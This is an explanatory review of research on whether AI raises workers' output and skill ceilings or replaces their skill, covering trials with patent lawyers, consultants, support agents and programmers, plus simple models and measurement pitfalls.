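# Does AI raise the limit of what people can do, or replace their skill? The augmentation and automation debate

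## The question and its terms: ceiling, floor, augmentation and automation

The augmentation and automation debate is about whether artificial intelligence (AI) extends what people can achieve or does the work in their place, making their skill less valuable. Economists argued over earlier machines in much the same terms. The debate reached office work in earnest after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and anyone with a browser could use a large language model, a program that writes text and code in response to ordinary requests.

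Patent lawyers make a good test case because novices and experts write the same kind of document. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, ran a three-month trial with 133 of them at 11 American firms. Two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random, got an AI assistant for drafting patents, and the rest went without until the study ended, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. Both juniors and seniors (those with seven or more years in practice) wrote better drafts with the tool. The researchers then took the tool away and tested the lawyers' own judgment. Seniors who had spent 90 days with AI did better than those who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by two of the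 researchers. Google supplied the tool, ran the study and employs every author except the economist David Autor, though the result for juniors does not favor its product.

Did AI raise the ceiling for the junior lawyer? That depends on which of three things one is asking:

1. What can the person produce with AI?
2. What can the person do without it?
3. Does anyone still need the person?

The juniors produced better drafts, but their unaided judgment did not improve. The trial could not show whether law firms will keep hiring juniors, because everyone in it already had a job and the researchers had fixed the task. Answering that question requires evidence from firms. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's Claude models described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing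 at Anthropic*, found more code per person and more sales per representative at the company, while junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the jobs it was hiring for. So AI can make a company's employees more productive while fewer beginners are hired.

### Two ceilings and a floor

The word "ceiling" covers two quantities. A person's *output ceiling* is the best result they can produce with AI available, and their *skill ceiling* is the best result they can produce without it. The *floor* is the lowest level of output in a group of people with access to AI.

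At any given moment, a person's output ceiling should be at least as high as their skill ceiling, because they can choose not to use AI. In practice, this holds only for people who know when to ignore the tool, since a bad suggestion may mislead someone who would have done fine alone. Over time, the two ceilings can move in opposite directions. Suppose a translator's best work scores 70 out of 100 unaided and 80 with AI. She leaves the first drafts to the AI for two years. Her skill ceiling falls to 60 because she is out of practice, while a newer model raises her output ceiling to 90. A client who sees only the finished translations notices only the improvement, but on a day when the tool is down, the best she can score drops from 90 to 60.

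Those numbers are invented, but a trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found that output rose with AI while unaided skill did not. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave consultants, most of whom had never coded, data science problems from outside their field. Some used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a control group used ordinary web resources. The GPT-4 group scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Afterwards everyone answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the GPT-4 group did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while the wearer has it on. Participants did at most two 90-minute tasks, which is little time to learn data science by any method, so the 90-day patent trial is a better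 test of learning. Average unaided skill did not fall in either trial, but it did not rise along with output.

Most trials report averages, which measure neither the ceiling nor the floor. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI assistant closed 75% of the gap in average performance between more and less educated participants on the same business problem. But among participants with AI, about 21% of the more educated reached the top band of scores, compared with about 13% of the less educated.

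### Augmentation, automation, and the move from assistants to agents

*Augmentation* is AI use in which the person still does part of the task and produces more or better work. *Automation* is AI use in which the AI does the task in the person's place. Sorting real cases takes some judgment. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types in the March edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. Two count as automation. These are directive use ("translate this document") and feedback loops, where the user asks for an edit and then for a more casual version. The other three types, working on a piece over several rounds, checking one's work, and learning, count as augmentation.

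This scheme classifies conversations, not jobs. An engineer who asks Claude to translate a German manual has automated the translation but is now better equipped to do engineering. A professional translator who makes the same request has automated the core of the job. Automating a task can therefore augment a worker, depending on what else the worker does. The argument over whether firms should aim to automate or augment is about the value of the tasks left over.

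How much of the task stays with the person also depends on whether the AI is an assistant or an agent. An *assistant* makes suggestions and the person decides what to do. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a customer-support worker two months into the job whose screen offers questions to ask and ways to explain the answer. The worker still runs the conversation and can ignore any of the suggestions. An *agent* is given a goal and works through the steps itself, running commands and editing files, then returns a result.

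Blog posts illustrate the difference. According to the June edition of the same index (Anthropic, 2026), the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times in the median chat that produces a blog post. In Claude Code, the company's agent for programming work, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Agent sessions more often run on stronger models, but Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code when both products used the same model, so the stronger models do not explain the gap. "Assistant" and "agent" therefore describe how a model is used, and the same model can be either.

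When a person works with an agent, their share of the work becomes saying what they want and checking what comes back. The checking is at risk because agents produce so much. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If nobody reads it, the person does little beyond making the request, and the use has shifted from augmentation to automation without anyone deciding that it should.

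### Who thinks what about the ceiling

Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who worked on another early trial at BCG, described three possibilities in 2023. AI might be a leveler that brings weak performers up to the level of strong ones, an escalator that lifts everyone and roughly preserves their ranking, or a kingmaker that gives enormous gains to a few people with a gift for working with AI. The evidence at the time favoured levelling, but Mollick thought that might not last, because GPT-4 may have been too weak to help the best people, or they may have needed more practice with it.

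The most optimistic position is that AI raises everyone's maximum. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in *Three Observations* (2025) that within a decade everyone on earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person could in 2025. This forecast is about output and implies nothing about what those people could do unaided. The investor Tunguz makes a more modest claim based on his own writing, which he does by instructing an agent line by line. He had expected the work to shrink, but his number of edits held steady, and he concluded that AI raises the ceiling of what the same effort produces.

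Bedor, who leads software engineers, disagrees about the ceiling in *AI is a Floor Raiser, not a Ceiling Raiser*. Bedor grants that AI transforms the early part of learning, because it can explain a subject at the level where the learner is stuck. But Bedor argues that mastery stays hard because models learn from text, which is scarce on advanced topics and contradictory on controversial ones, and that people who ask for answers instead of explanations stop improving at whatever level the AI can reach. A commenter in the thread *AI is a floor raiser, not a ceiling raiser* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, complained that the post's charts were conjecture and that recent studies showed AI widening inequality. The charts are sketches. A deeper worry is that the argument depends on how models handled advanced material in about mid-2025, and the level at which these learners plateau rises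 as AI improves.

Mitra argues in *AI Raises the Floor, But It Lowers the Ceiling* that AI reduces the quality of the best work. Companies that use the same tools, trained on the same data, produce increasingly similar work, such as polished copy that could belong to anyone and code that is good enough but sloppy. But people can always switch the AI off, so it seems unable to lower the limit of what they can do, and by the end of the post Mitra too says that the ceiling is still there. The claim makes more sense if it means that people stop improving their work sooner. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found something similar among professional illustrators in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. AI sped up the early gains in quality but made further effort much less rewarding, and a significant number of the illustrators settled for a worse final picture to save time.

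Others think AI favours those who are already expert. The blog post *AI Tools Are Multipliers, Not Equalizers* argues that AI takes a beginner from 1 to 10 and an expert from 10 to 100, so the gap between them grows from 9 to 90. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that if today's gains come mainly from people who built their judgment before AI existed, the gains may not outlast that generation. In Mollick's kingmaker claim, by contrast, the winners are good at using AI and need not be the best at the job.

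Some of this disagreement disappears when what people produce with AI is separated from what they can do without it. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI in the patent trial was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", which supports the levellers on the first question and the multiplier camp on the second. The two camps still disagree about output, because the levellers expect the gap between beginners and experts to shrink and the multiplier camp expects it to grow, and they cannot both be right about the same task and the same model.

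### How to read the evidence

In March 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after allowing for task, model and country. Practice may explain the difference, but early adopters may also have been better at using AI from the start, or people who got poor results may have given up and left the data. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning who has the AI. With enough participants, the two groups should then differ on average only in whether they have the tool.

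Trials score work on different scales, so researchers often convert the results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. They divide the difference between the group averages by that spread. In the patent trial, the lawyers' drafts improved by 0.38 SD after 90 days. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a lawyer from the middle of the group without AI to about the 65th percentile. The same improvement looks smaller in a more varied group, because a gain of five points is 0.5 SD where the spread is ten points but only 0.25 SD where it is twenty.

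Even a well-run trial has a narrow scope. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the best-known experiments give workers a tool and assign everyone the same task. In real firms, juniors and seniors do different tasks, and the juniors' tasks are often the ones AI does best. Such experiments also can't capture a manager's decision not to open a position. In *AI and jobs*, a literature review, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that over 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and that most tested models from the GPT family.

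Whether AI helps or hinders can also depend on how recent the model is. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten original programmers who returned (METR, 2026).

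That second figure is very uncertain. Its confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 38% less time to 9% more, which includes no change at all. The sample had also become skewed. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimate and calls the data very weak evidence of its size. Still, the 19% slowdown was measured with two Claude models from early 2025 and can't be treated as a general fact about AI and programmers.

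A newer model can also change what a trial measures. The BCG trial used data science problems chosen so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone and the consultants had to contribute something. If a newer model can solve the same problems unaided, the trial measures whether consultants improve on an answer that was already right, rather than augmentation.

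## Five ways AI can change output at different skill levels

AI can narrow or widen the gap in output between beginners and experts in several ways, which differ in how they affect the best worker. Five formulas distinguish these cases. In each, *s* is what a person produces without AI and *a* is what the AI produces alone, scored on the same scale.

### The formulas and a worked example

Suppose three workers score 40, 60 and 90 without AI on a scale with no maximum, and the AI alone scores 70. The table shows each worker's score with AI under each formula. The gap is the best worker's score minus the weakest worker's, and the ratio is the best worker's score divided by the weakest worker's.

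| Formula | Worker at 40 | Worker at 60 | Worker at 90 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: s | 40 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 2.25 |
| Fixed boost: s + b, with b = 20 | 60 | 80 | 110 | 50 | 1.83 |
| Proportional boost: s(1 + g), with g = 25% | 50 | 75 | 112.5 | 62.5 | 2.25 |
| Replacement: the larger of s and a | 70 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 1.29 |
| Pull toward the AI: s + w(a − s), with w = 0.5 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 25 | 1.45 |
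| Boost that grows with skill: s + ks², with k = 0.005 | 48 | 78 | 130.5 | 82.5 | 2.72 |

A *fixed boost* adds the same number of points to everyone's score, in this case 20. A tool that puts every report into the right format might work like this. The best worker rises from 90 to 110. The gap stays at 50 points, but the ratio of the higher score to the lower one falls because 20 points is a larger share of a low score.

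A *proportional boost* raises everyone's output by the same percentage, as when AI saves each worker the same share of their time. The ratio between workers' outputs stays the same, but the absolute gap grows. The blog post that calls AI a multiplier describes this case, since its expert produces ten times as much as its beginner both with and without AI.

Under *replacement*, workers hand the task over whenever the AI would do it better. The two weaker workers both end up at 70, and the best one doesn't use the AI and stays at 90. This is close to Bedor's description of AI as a floor raiser. This outcome depends on workers knowing when the AI is better than they are.

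People who can't tell whether the AI's answer is better than their own may mix the two, which gives the *pull* formula. The weight w is the fraction of the way they move toward the AI's level. If w is 0.5 and the AI's level is 70, the weaker workers improve but the best one drops from 90 to 80. Mitra's claim that AI makes the best work worse fits this formula.

The last formula describes work where a person has to direct the AI and catch its mistakes, so people who know the task better get more out of the AI. The gains are 8, 18 and 40.5 points. This is the only one of the five formulas that increases the ratio.

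Replacement and pull both produce *compression*, a narrowing of the gap in points between weaker and stronger performers. The best performers keep their level under replacement but lose ground under pull, so averages for two groups are not enough to tell them apart. In the business-problem experiment from *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, run with GPT-4.1 in late 2025, AI raised scores by 1.24 SD among less educated participants and 0.83 SD among more educated ones. A fixed boost would not produce such different gains. A pull with a weight of about 0.75 would, but replacement could produce similar gains if many people in both groups scored below the AI's level.

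Which formula applies probably depends on the task. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) argues that on routine tasks AI raises novices to a level of competence that experts already have, while on complex tasks only experts can tell good output from plausible errors. In the studies that *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews, AI levelled performance when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or when its output was reliably good. It widened gaps or did harm when users had to decide what to accept. The reliability of the output seems a better guide than the complexity of the task, because a complex task no longer needs much expert direction once a model does it well.

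The formulas also assume that one number, s, determines how much a person gains. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little or even lost. If that skill is unrelated to s, the average gain is the same at every level of s, so the averages look like a fixed boost even though individuals gain very different amounts.

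### What happens when the AI gets better

If the AI's own score rises from 70 to 95, all three workers produce 95 under replacement. Skill no longer affects output, but the best worker's ceiling has risen from 90 to 95, so "AI raises the ceiling" and "AI makes skill irrelevant" are both true in this case.

Under pull, with the same weight of 0.5, the workers reach 67.5, 77.5 and 92.5. The best worker now gains from AI instead of losing, but the gap between the best and weakest workers is still 25 points. That gap depends on how much weight people give the AI, not on how good the AI is.

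Most jobs involve several tasks, and AI may take over only some of them. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) applies the replacement rule to one task at a time. In one version of its model, a job has two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the worker's skills at the two tasks. A worker with a skill of 40 at both tasks produces 40, and a worker with 90 at both produces 90.

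Suppose AI can do the first task but not the second:

- With an AI ability of 90, the weaker worker hands over the first task and produces 60 (the square root of 90 × 40). The stronger worker gains nothing and still produces 90. The gap has shrunk from 50 to 30.
- With an AI ability of 160, both workers hand over the first task. They produce 80 and 120, and the gap is back up to 40.
- With an AI ability of 360, they produce 120 and 180. The gap is 60, wider than it was before AI.

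Once the AI beats both workers at the first task, they differ only at the second. Further improvements to the AI then act as a proportional boost, widening the absolute gap in output but keeping the ratio at 1.5. So a trial in which one model compresses the gap can't show that a better model would compress it further.

The gap can also widen from the start if the stronger worker is weak at the task that AI takes over. Suppose one worker has skills of 50 and 98 at two tasks and produces 70, while another has skills of 80 and 20 and produces 40. An AI with an ability of 70 at the first task helps only the first worker, whose output rises to about 83, so the gap grows from 30 to about 43.

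It therefore matters whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others. In American survey data, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a college admissions test, and the correlation wasn't negative in any industry or occupation. They think this helps explain why AI narrowed gaps between workers in seven of the ten experiments they list, since the models were better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best. The correlation may be different within a firm, though, because if a firm hires people of about the same overall ability, those who are stronger at one task will tend to be weaker at another.

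Benzell and Myers also assume that workers know exactly how good the AI is. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since in some experiments people did worse with AI than without it.

### Measurement traps

Even with a good experiment, the way researchers report the results can make one formula look like another. The fixed boost in the table gives everyone 20 points, which is a gain of 50% for the weakest worker, 33% for the middle one and 22% for the best. Those percentages look like compression, so a study that gives only percentages can't rule out a fixed boost. The proportional boost has the opposite problem, because a uniform 25% becomes 10, 15 and 22.5 points, with the largest gain going to the best worker.

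Percentage gains also depend on how generous the grader is. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with BCG consultants in which people and GPT-4 graded the same answers. Consultants who used GPT-4 after some training in prompting scored higher than the control group by 1.48 points according to the human graders and 1.35 points according to GPT-4. These gains are similar in points, but they are 34% and 19% as percentages because GPT-4 gave the control group much higher marks than the human graders did.

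**A top mark.** A grading scale that stops at 100 hides any gains the best workers make beyond it. Under the fixed boost, the three workers would score 60, 80 and 100, so the gap would appear to shrink from 50 to 40. Under the proportional boost, they would score 50, 75 and 100, and the gap would appear unchanged. The boost that grows with skill would appear to widen the gap by only 2 points instead of 32.5. Scores bunched at the top would be a sign of this effect. In the business-problem experiment, scores remained spread out with AI, so the top mark does not explain the whole narrowing.

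**Regression to the mean.** Researchers often sort people by their score on a first task and then compare how much each group improves. Any single score is partly luck. Suppose two workers, neither using AI, both average 60, but one has a bad day and scores 50 while the other has a good day and scores 70. Next time both will probably score around 60, so the "weak" worker will appear to have gained 10 points and the "strong" one to have lost 10.

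Dell'Acqua and colleagues split the AI users by their first score and compared each half before and after. Across the experiment, an extra point on the first task predicted only 0.17 points on the second, so regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the difference between the halves. A reader of One Useful Thing, Mollick's newsletter, suggested splitting the control group the same way to see how much its bottom half improves without AI. Grouping people by something other than a test score, such as education in the business-problem experiment, also avoids this problem.

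The trap is harder to avoid in small studies without a separate first test. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared stories by 38 primary-school children. Each child made up one story with a paper storyboard and another with StoryPrompt, a system that supplies AI-generated keywords and pictures. On a five-point scale, the third of children with the best storyboard stories scored an average of 0.29 points lower with AI, while the bottom third scored 0.81 points higher. Children who scored one point higher on the storyboard story scored only 0.24 points higher on the AI story on average, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.76 in the pull formula.

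AI may be causing some of this. The child with the best storyboard story fell from 4.65 to 3.30 with AI, and asked in frustration whether she could type her own keywords. But the best children would also tend to fall back if their first scores were partly luck. Fan and colleagues tried using different graders for the first score and for the gain, which accounts for luck in the grading but not for a child having a good day the first time.

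Luck alone would leave the overall spread of scores about the same, because different children would have good days the second time. With AI, the spread was about a third smaller, which suggests that some compression was real, though probably less than a weight of 0.76 implies. With only 38 children, this is a rough estimate.

**Speed without quality.** On a BCG task chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 and prompting training took about 26 minutes, compared with 38 for the control group, but they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 84%. Measuring only time would have shown a large gain.

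The average effect of giving people access to a tool depends on both how much each use helps and how often they use it. In an Alibaba customer-service trial, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that usage was 39.3% among the lowest-rated agents and 18.3% among the highest-rated, so access could appear to help lower-rated agents more even if each use helped everyone equally.

### When people choose how hard to work

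The five formulas leave out effort. A person who gets help from AI may produce more, or produce the same amount with less effort. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model that choice mathematically in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*. In their model, a worker's skill, effort and help from AI add up to a total input, and output rises with that total but with diminishing returns. Effort is a burden, so the worker adds more only until the extra output is no longer worth it.

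Suppose each unit of input up to 100 adds one unit of output, each unit beyond 100 adds half a unit, and a unit of effort costs the worker 0.8. Everyone then works until their total reaches 100. Without AI, workers with skills of 40, 60 and 90 put in 60, 40 and 10 units of effort, and all three produce 100. (Here the numbers 40, 60 and 90 stand for skill alone, not for unaided output as in the table.)

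If each worker then gets 30 units of help from AI, the two less skilled workers cut their effort to 30 and 10 and still produce 100. The most skilled worker stops making any effort, but skill and AI together now come to 120 and produce an output of 110. AI therefore raises output only for the most skilled worker. Someone who measured output alone would conclude that AI had done nothing for the other two, even though it reduced their effort.

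The flat stretch, where better AI only replaces effort, occurs only if every hour of work is equally tiring. If each extra hour is more tiring than the last, better AI raises output throughout. Better AI never lowers output in this basic version of the model, but Aouad and colleagues identify two additions that can make it do so.

**Skill that fades without practice.** In this example, workers move between skill levels of 40 and 90. They move up faster when they make more effort, and they slip back at a constant rate. They think only about today's task, not how it affects their future skill. With 30 units of help, the less skilled workers produce 100 and the more skilled ones 110. If a third of the workforce is at the higher level, average output is about 103.

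With 60 units of help, the less skilled workers still produce 100, but now without effort, and the more skilled ones produce 125. Because the less skilled workers get no practice, few of them ever move up. If only 2% of the workforce remains at the higher level, average output falls to 100.5. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, since the average falls even though neither group produces less than before, because many more workers are now in the less skilled group.

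Output falls like this only if skill fades fast enough and responds strongly enough to effort, relative to how strongly output responds to AI. If people learned at the same rate however hard they worked, better AI would never lower output. When output falls, it starts to rise again once the AI is so good that nobody makes any effort, because there is no practice left to lose. Whether real skills fade this fast has to be tested. The 90-day patent trial found no average decline in the junior lawyers' unaided judgment.

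**AI that sometimes fails.** In this version, the AI either helps or contributes nothing, and workers must decide how much effort to make before they know which. Suppose a task is worth at most 100 points, and a beginner with no skill counts the effort of producing each point as a loss of 0.3 points. Without AI, the beginner does the whole task and produces 100 points.

Now the beginner gets an AI that works 80% of the time. If it can do half the task, the beginner does the other half. Output is 100 when the AI works and 50 when it fails, for an average of 90. If a better model can do the whole task but fails just as often, the beginner's effort matters only in the 20% of cases where the AI fails. Each point's worth of effort then adds 0.2 points on average, less than the 0.3 needed to make it worthwhile, so the beginner does nothing and average output falls to 80.

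The beginner's choice makes sense, because doing nothing and relying on the AI is worth 80 to them, while doing the whole task alone is worth 70 (100 minus 30 for the effort). But an employer or client who cares only about the finished work is worse off. A less reliable AI would remove this problem: if it worked only 60% of the time, each unit of effort would add 0.4 points, and the beginner would go back to doing the whole task.

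In general, the result requires returns to fall faster and faster as input grows. The example is an extreme case, because each unit of input adds a full point up to 100 and nothing after that. A report that has to meet a fixed standard might be similar. Better AI always raises output if returns fall more and more slowly as input grows, or if workers can see whether the AI has failed before they decide how hard to work.

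Aouad and colleagues do not fit their theoretical model to data, but the illustrators who stopped early in the study by Chen and colleagues behaved much as the model predicts.

Aouad and colleagues then model workers whose skill fades without practice and who use an AI that sometimes fails. They assume that more skilled people are better at spotting the failures. Skilled workers notice when the AI has failed and do the work themselves, which keeps them in practice. Less skilled workers are more likely to accept the bad output and miss the practice. For some combinations of how reliable the AI is and how much effort the work takes, a sufficiently capable AI can split the workforce over time into a more skilled group and a less skilled one, with few people in between. The model would not produce this split if everyone were equally good at spotting failures.

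## Why weaker performers often gain most

AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in most of the experiments that Benzell and Myers list. One explanation is that the models learned from the work of people who are good at the job, so they suggest to everyone what a strong performer would do. These suggestions help weaker workers more because strong performers already work that way. If this explanation is right, the people whose work the AI imitates should gain the least.

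### Copying the best support agents

The most detailed evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, which a journal published in its final form in 2025, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines. Chats lasted 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. In late 2020 the company began to give agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than two years older than ChatGPT. It worked as follows:

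1. The firm that built the tool collected past chats and labelled them by outcome, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took.
2. It trained the model on these chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers.
3. During a new chat, the model suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent could see these.
4. The agent used the suggestion, edited it or ignored it.

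The extra weight on top performers matters because much of what they do isn't in any manual. For example, the best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution. This takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. A model that learns to predict a successful agent's next message picks up this habit from examples, so nobody has to write it down as a rule.

Suppose handling a hard chat well takes ten such habits. A new agent has four, a veteran has nine, and the model has learned the veteran's nine. The new agent can gain up to five habits from the tool, and the veteran none. This is the replacement formula applied to one habit at a time. The veteran gains only if the model has also learned the tenth habit from another veteran.

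The results look much like this. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, from about 1.4 issues an hour to 1.9, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Similarly, agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents in general at about 30%. A fixed or proportional boost doesn't fit these results, because either would have raised the top fifth too.

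The company could train only a few agents at a time, and managers chose when each one went, so access to the tool was not random. The researchers therefore compared each agent's change after getting the tool with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it. That comparison would mislead if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. A pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to get the tool, gave similar results. However, the researchers had no data on the pilot's control group, so they used all the other agents as the comparison group.

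Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in a one-day experiment, because the researchers ranked agents on three months of work. They also checked for it and found that issues resolved per hour rose in all three thirds of agents after the tool arrived. If luck explained the pattern, the top third's rate should have fallen.

### Did the weaker agents really pick up the stronger agents' habits?

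If they did, their chats should have become more alike. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. Chats by strong and weak agents had a similarity of 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. An agent's own chats had a similarity of 0.67 from one month to the next, so the two groups went about half of the way to that level. The weaker agents' writing changed more than the stronger agents' did, which suggests that the weaker agents were mostly becoming more like the stronger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since the customers' problems may have changed too.

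The gains also depended on how common the problem was. Chats about the most common topics, payroll and account access, became about 10% shorter, compared with 14% for moderately rare topics and 11% for the rarest. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, and the model had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, where the model had plenty of examples and the individual agent had few. Among equally common topics, chats became 15% shorter on those an agent had seen least and 10% shorter on those the agent had seen most.

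Agents at all skill levels followed the suggestions at similar rates, averaging 38%, so greater use does not seem to explain why weaker agents gained more here. In the Alibaba trial, lower-rated agents did use the tool more. Agents who followed the suggestions most in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least, though people may follow a tool more closely because it suits their work.

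The top fifth of agents worked at about the same speed as before, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both declines were statistically significant. The suggestions may have distracted these agents, or the agents may have accepted adequate replies to avoid the effort of writing better ones. In terms of the five formulas, the result is close to replacement with a little pull toward the AI.

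The tool depends on top agents for its best examples, but they came to follow its suggestions as quickly as everyone else did, even though they had the least to gain. If they write fewer replies of their own, later versions of the model could have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of this during the study. Agents who joined later, and so started with a newer version, gained as much in their first month as those who had joined earlier.

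The researchers could see how agents worked without the suggestions during software outages. Agents who had used the tool still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had it. The improvement was small if the outage came after one month with the tool and larger after three, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. So agents do seem to have kept some of the habits. But outages were rare, the chats during them may have been unusual, and the researchers could measure only how long those chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

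### Consultants and the jagged frontier

A general model such as GPT-4 can supply some of what a weaker worker lacks, even without special training on one company's best workers, because its training text includes a great deal of competent professional writing. The best-known test of this is the 2023 BCG experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*.

The 758 consultants who took part made up about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. Each first did a task without AI. The researchers then assigned them at random to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. Participants had a reason to do well, because the firm told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a credit that affects bonuses.

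About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch by answering 18 questions, ranging from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more questions and worked about 25% faster. On a ten-point scale, the average score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and training. Graders with experience in footwear design later re-marked all 18 answers and found slightly larger gains.

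The best consultants improved too. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 and training would outscore a randomly chosen consultant from the control group about 98% of the time. Random assignment had made the groups about equally able, so for the gap to be that large, the strongest consultants must have improved as well.

Most accounts understate how hard it is to establish whether the weaker consultants gained more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites gains of 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half, from an early version of the study. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives 31% and 11% for the published version. The average gain in quality also shrank between the two versions, from over 40% to 32%.

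To test for a fixed boost, one needs to know how far apart the halves started. Suppose the upper half was 22% ahead on the first task. That is realistic, because the spread of scores in the control group implies a lead of about 18% on the main task. If the lower half's first score counts as 100, the gains are as follows:

| | Lower half | Upper half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first task, without AI | 100 | 122 | 22 |
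| Gain, early version (43% and 17%) | 43 | 21 | 22 |
| Gain, published version (31% and 11%) | 31 | 13 | 18 |

The lower half gained at least twice as many points as the upper half in both versions, so the boost does not look like a fixed number of points. For 43% and 17% to be the same number of points, the upper half would have had to start two and a half times as high as the lower half.

But these gains include regression to the mean. An extra point on the first task predicted only 0.17 points on the second, so the upper half's lead of 22 points should shrink to about 4. The upper half should therefore appear to gain 18 points less than the lower half even if AI helped both equally. Those 18 points are the whole difference in the published version, so a fixed boost could have produced these numbers.

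This does not prove that the boost was fixed. Two-thirds of the people whose scores produced the 0.17 figure were using AI. If AI itself weakened the link between first and second scores, the calculation wrongly counts that effect as luck.

The spread of the scores doesn't point to compression either. If GPT-4 had mainly helped weak consultants catch up with strong ones, the spread should have shrunk, but it was larger with GPT-4: 0.45 points without AI, 0.52 with GPT-4 and training, and 0.61 with GPT-4 alone. Perhaps old differences in skill did shrink while new differences appeared in how well people used GPT-4. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 helped consultants of all levels with this task, but weak evidence that it helped the weaker ones more.

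The other half of the consultants worked on a task where GPT-4 made answers less accurate. They had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. The control group was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for consultants with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had both GPT-4 and training. Together, the two GPT-4 groups were right 19 percentage points less often than the control group.

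The shoe task and the brand task look about equally hard to a consultant, but they fall on opposite sides of what the researchers call the *jagged frontier*, the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and similar-looking tasks it does badly. GPT-4's answers didn't show which side a task was on. Training in prompting didn't help people find the boundary, and it may even have made them trust the tool more, though the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant.

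About 84% of the consultants would have solved the case on their own, so at least 14% of those with GPT-4, and at least 24% of those who also had training, must have failed a case they would have solved unaided. The published results do not show whether the most skilled consultants resisted the bad advice better than others.

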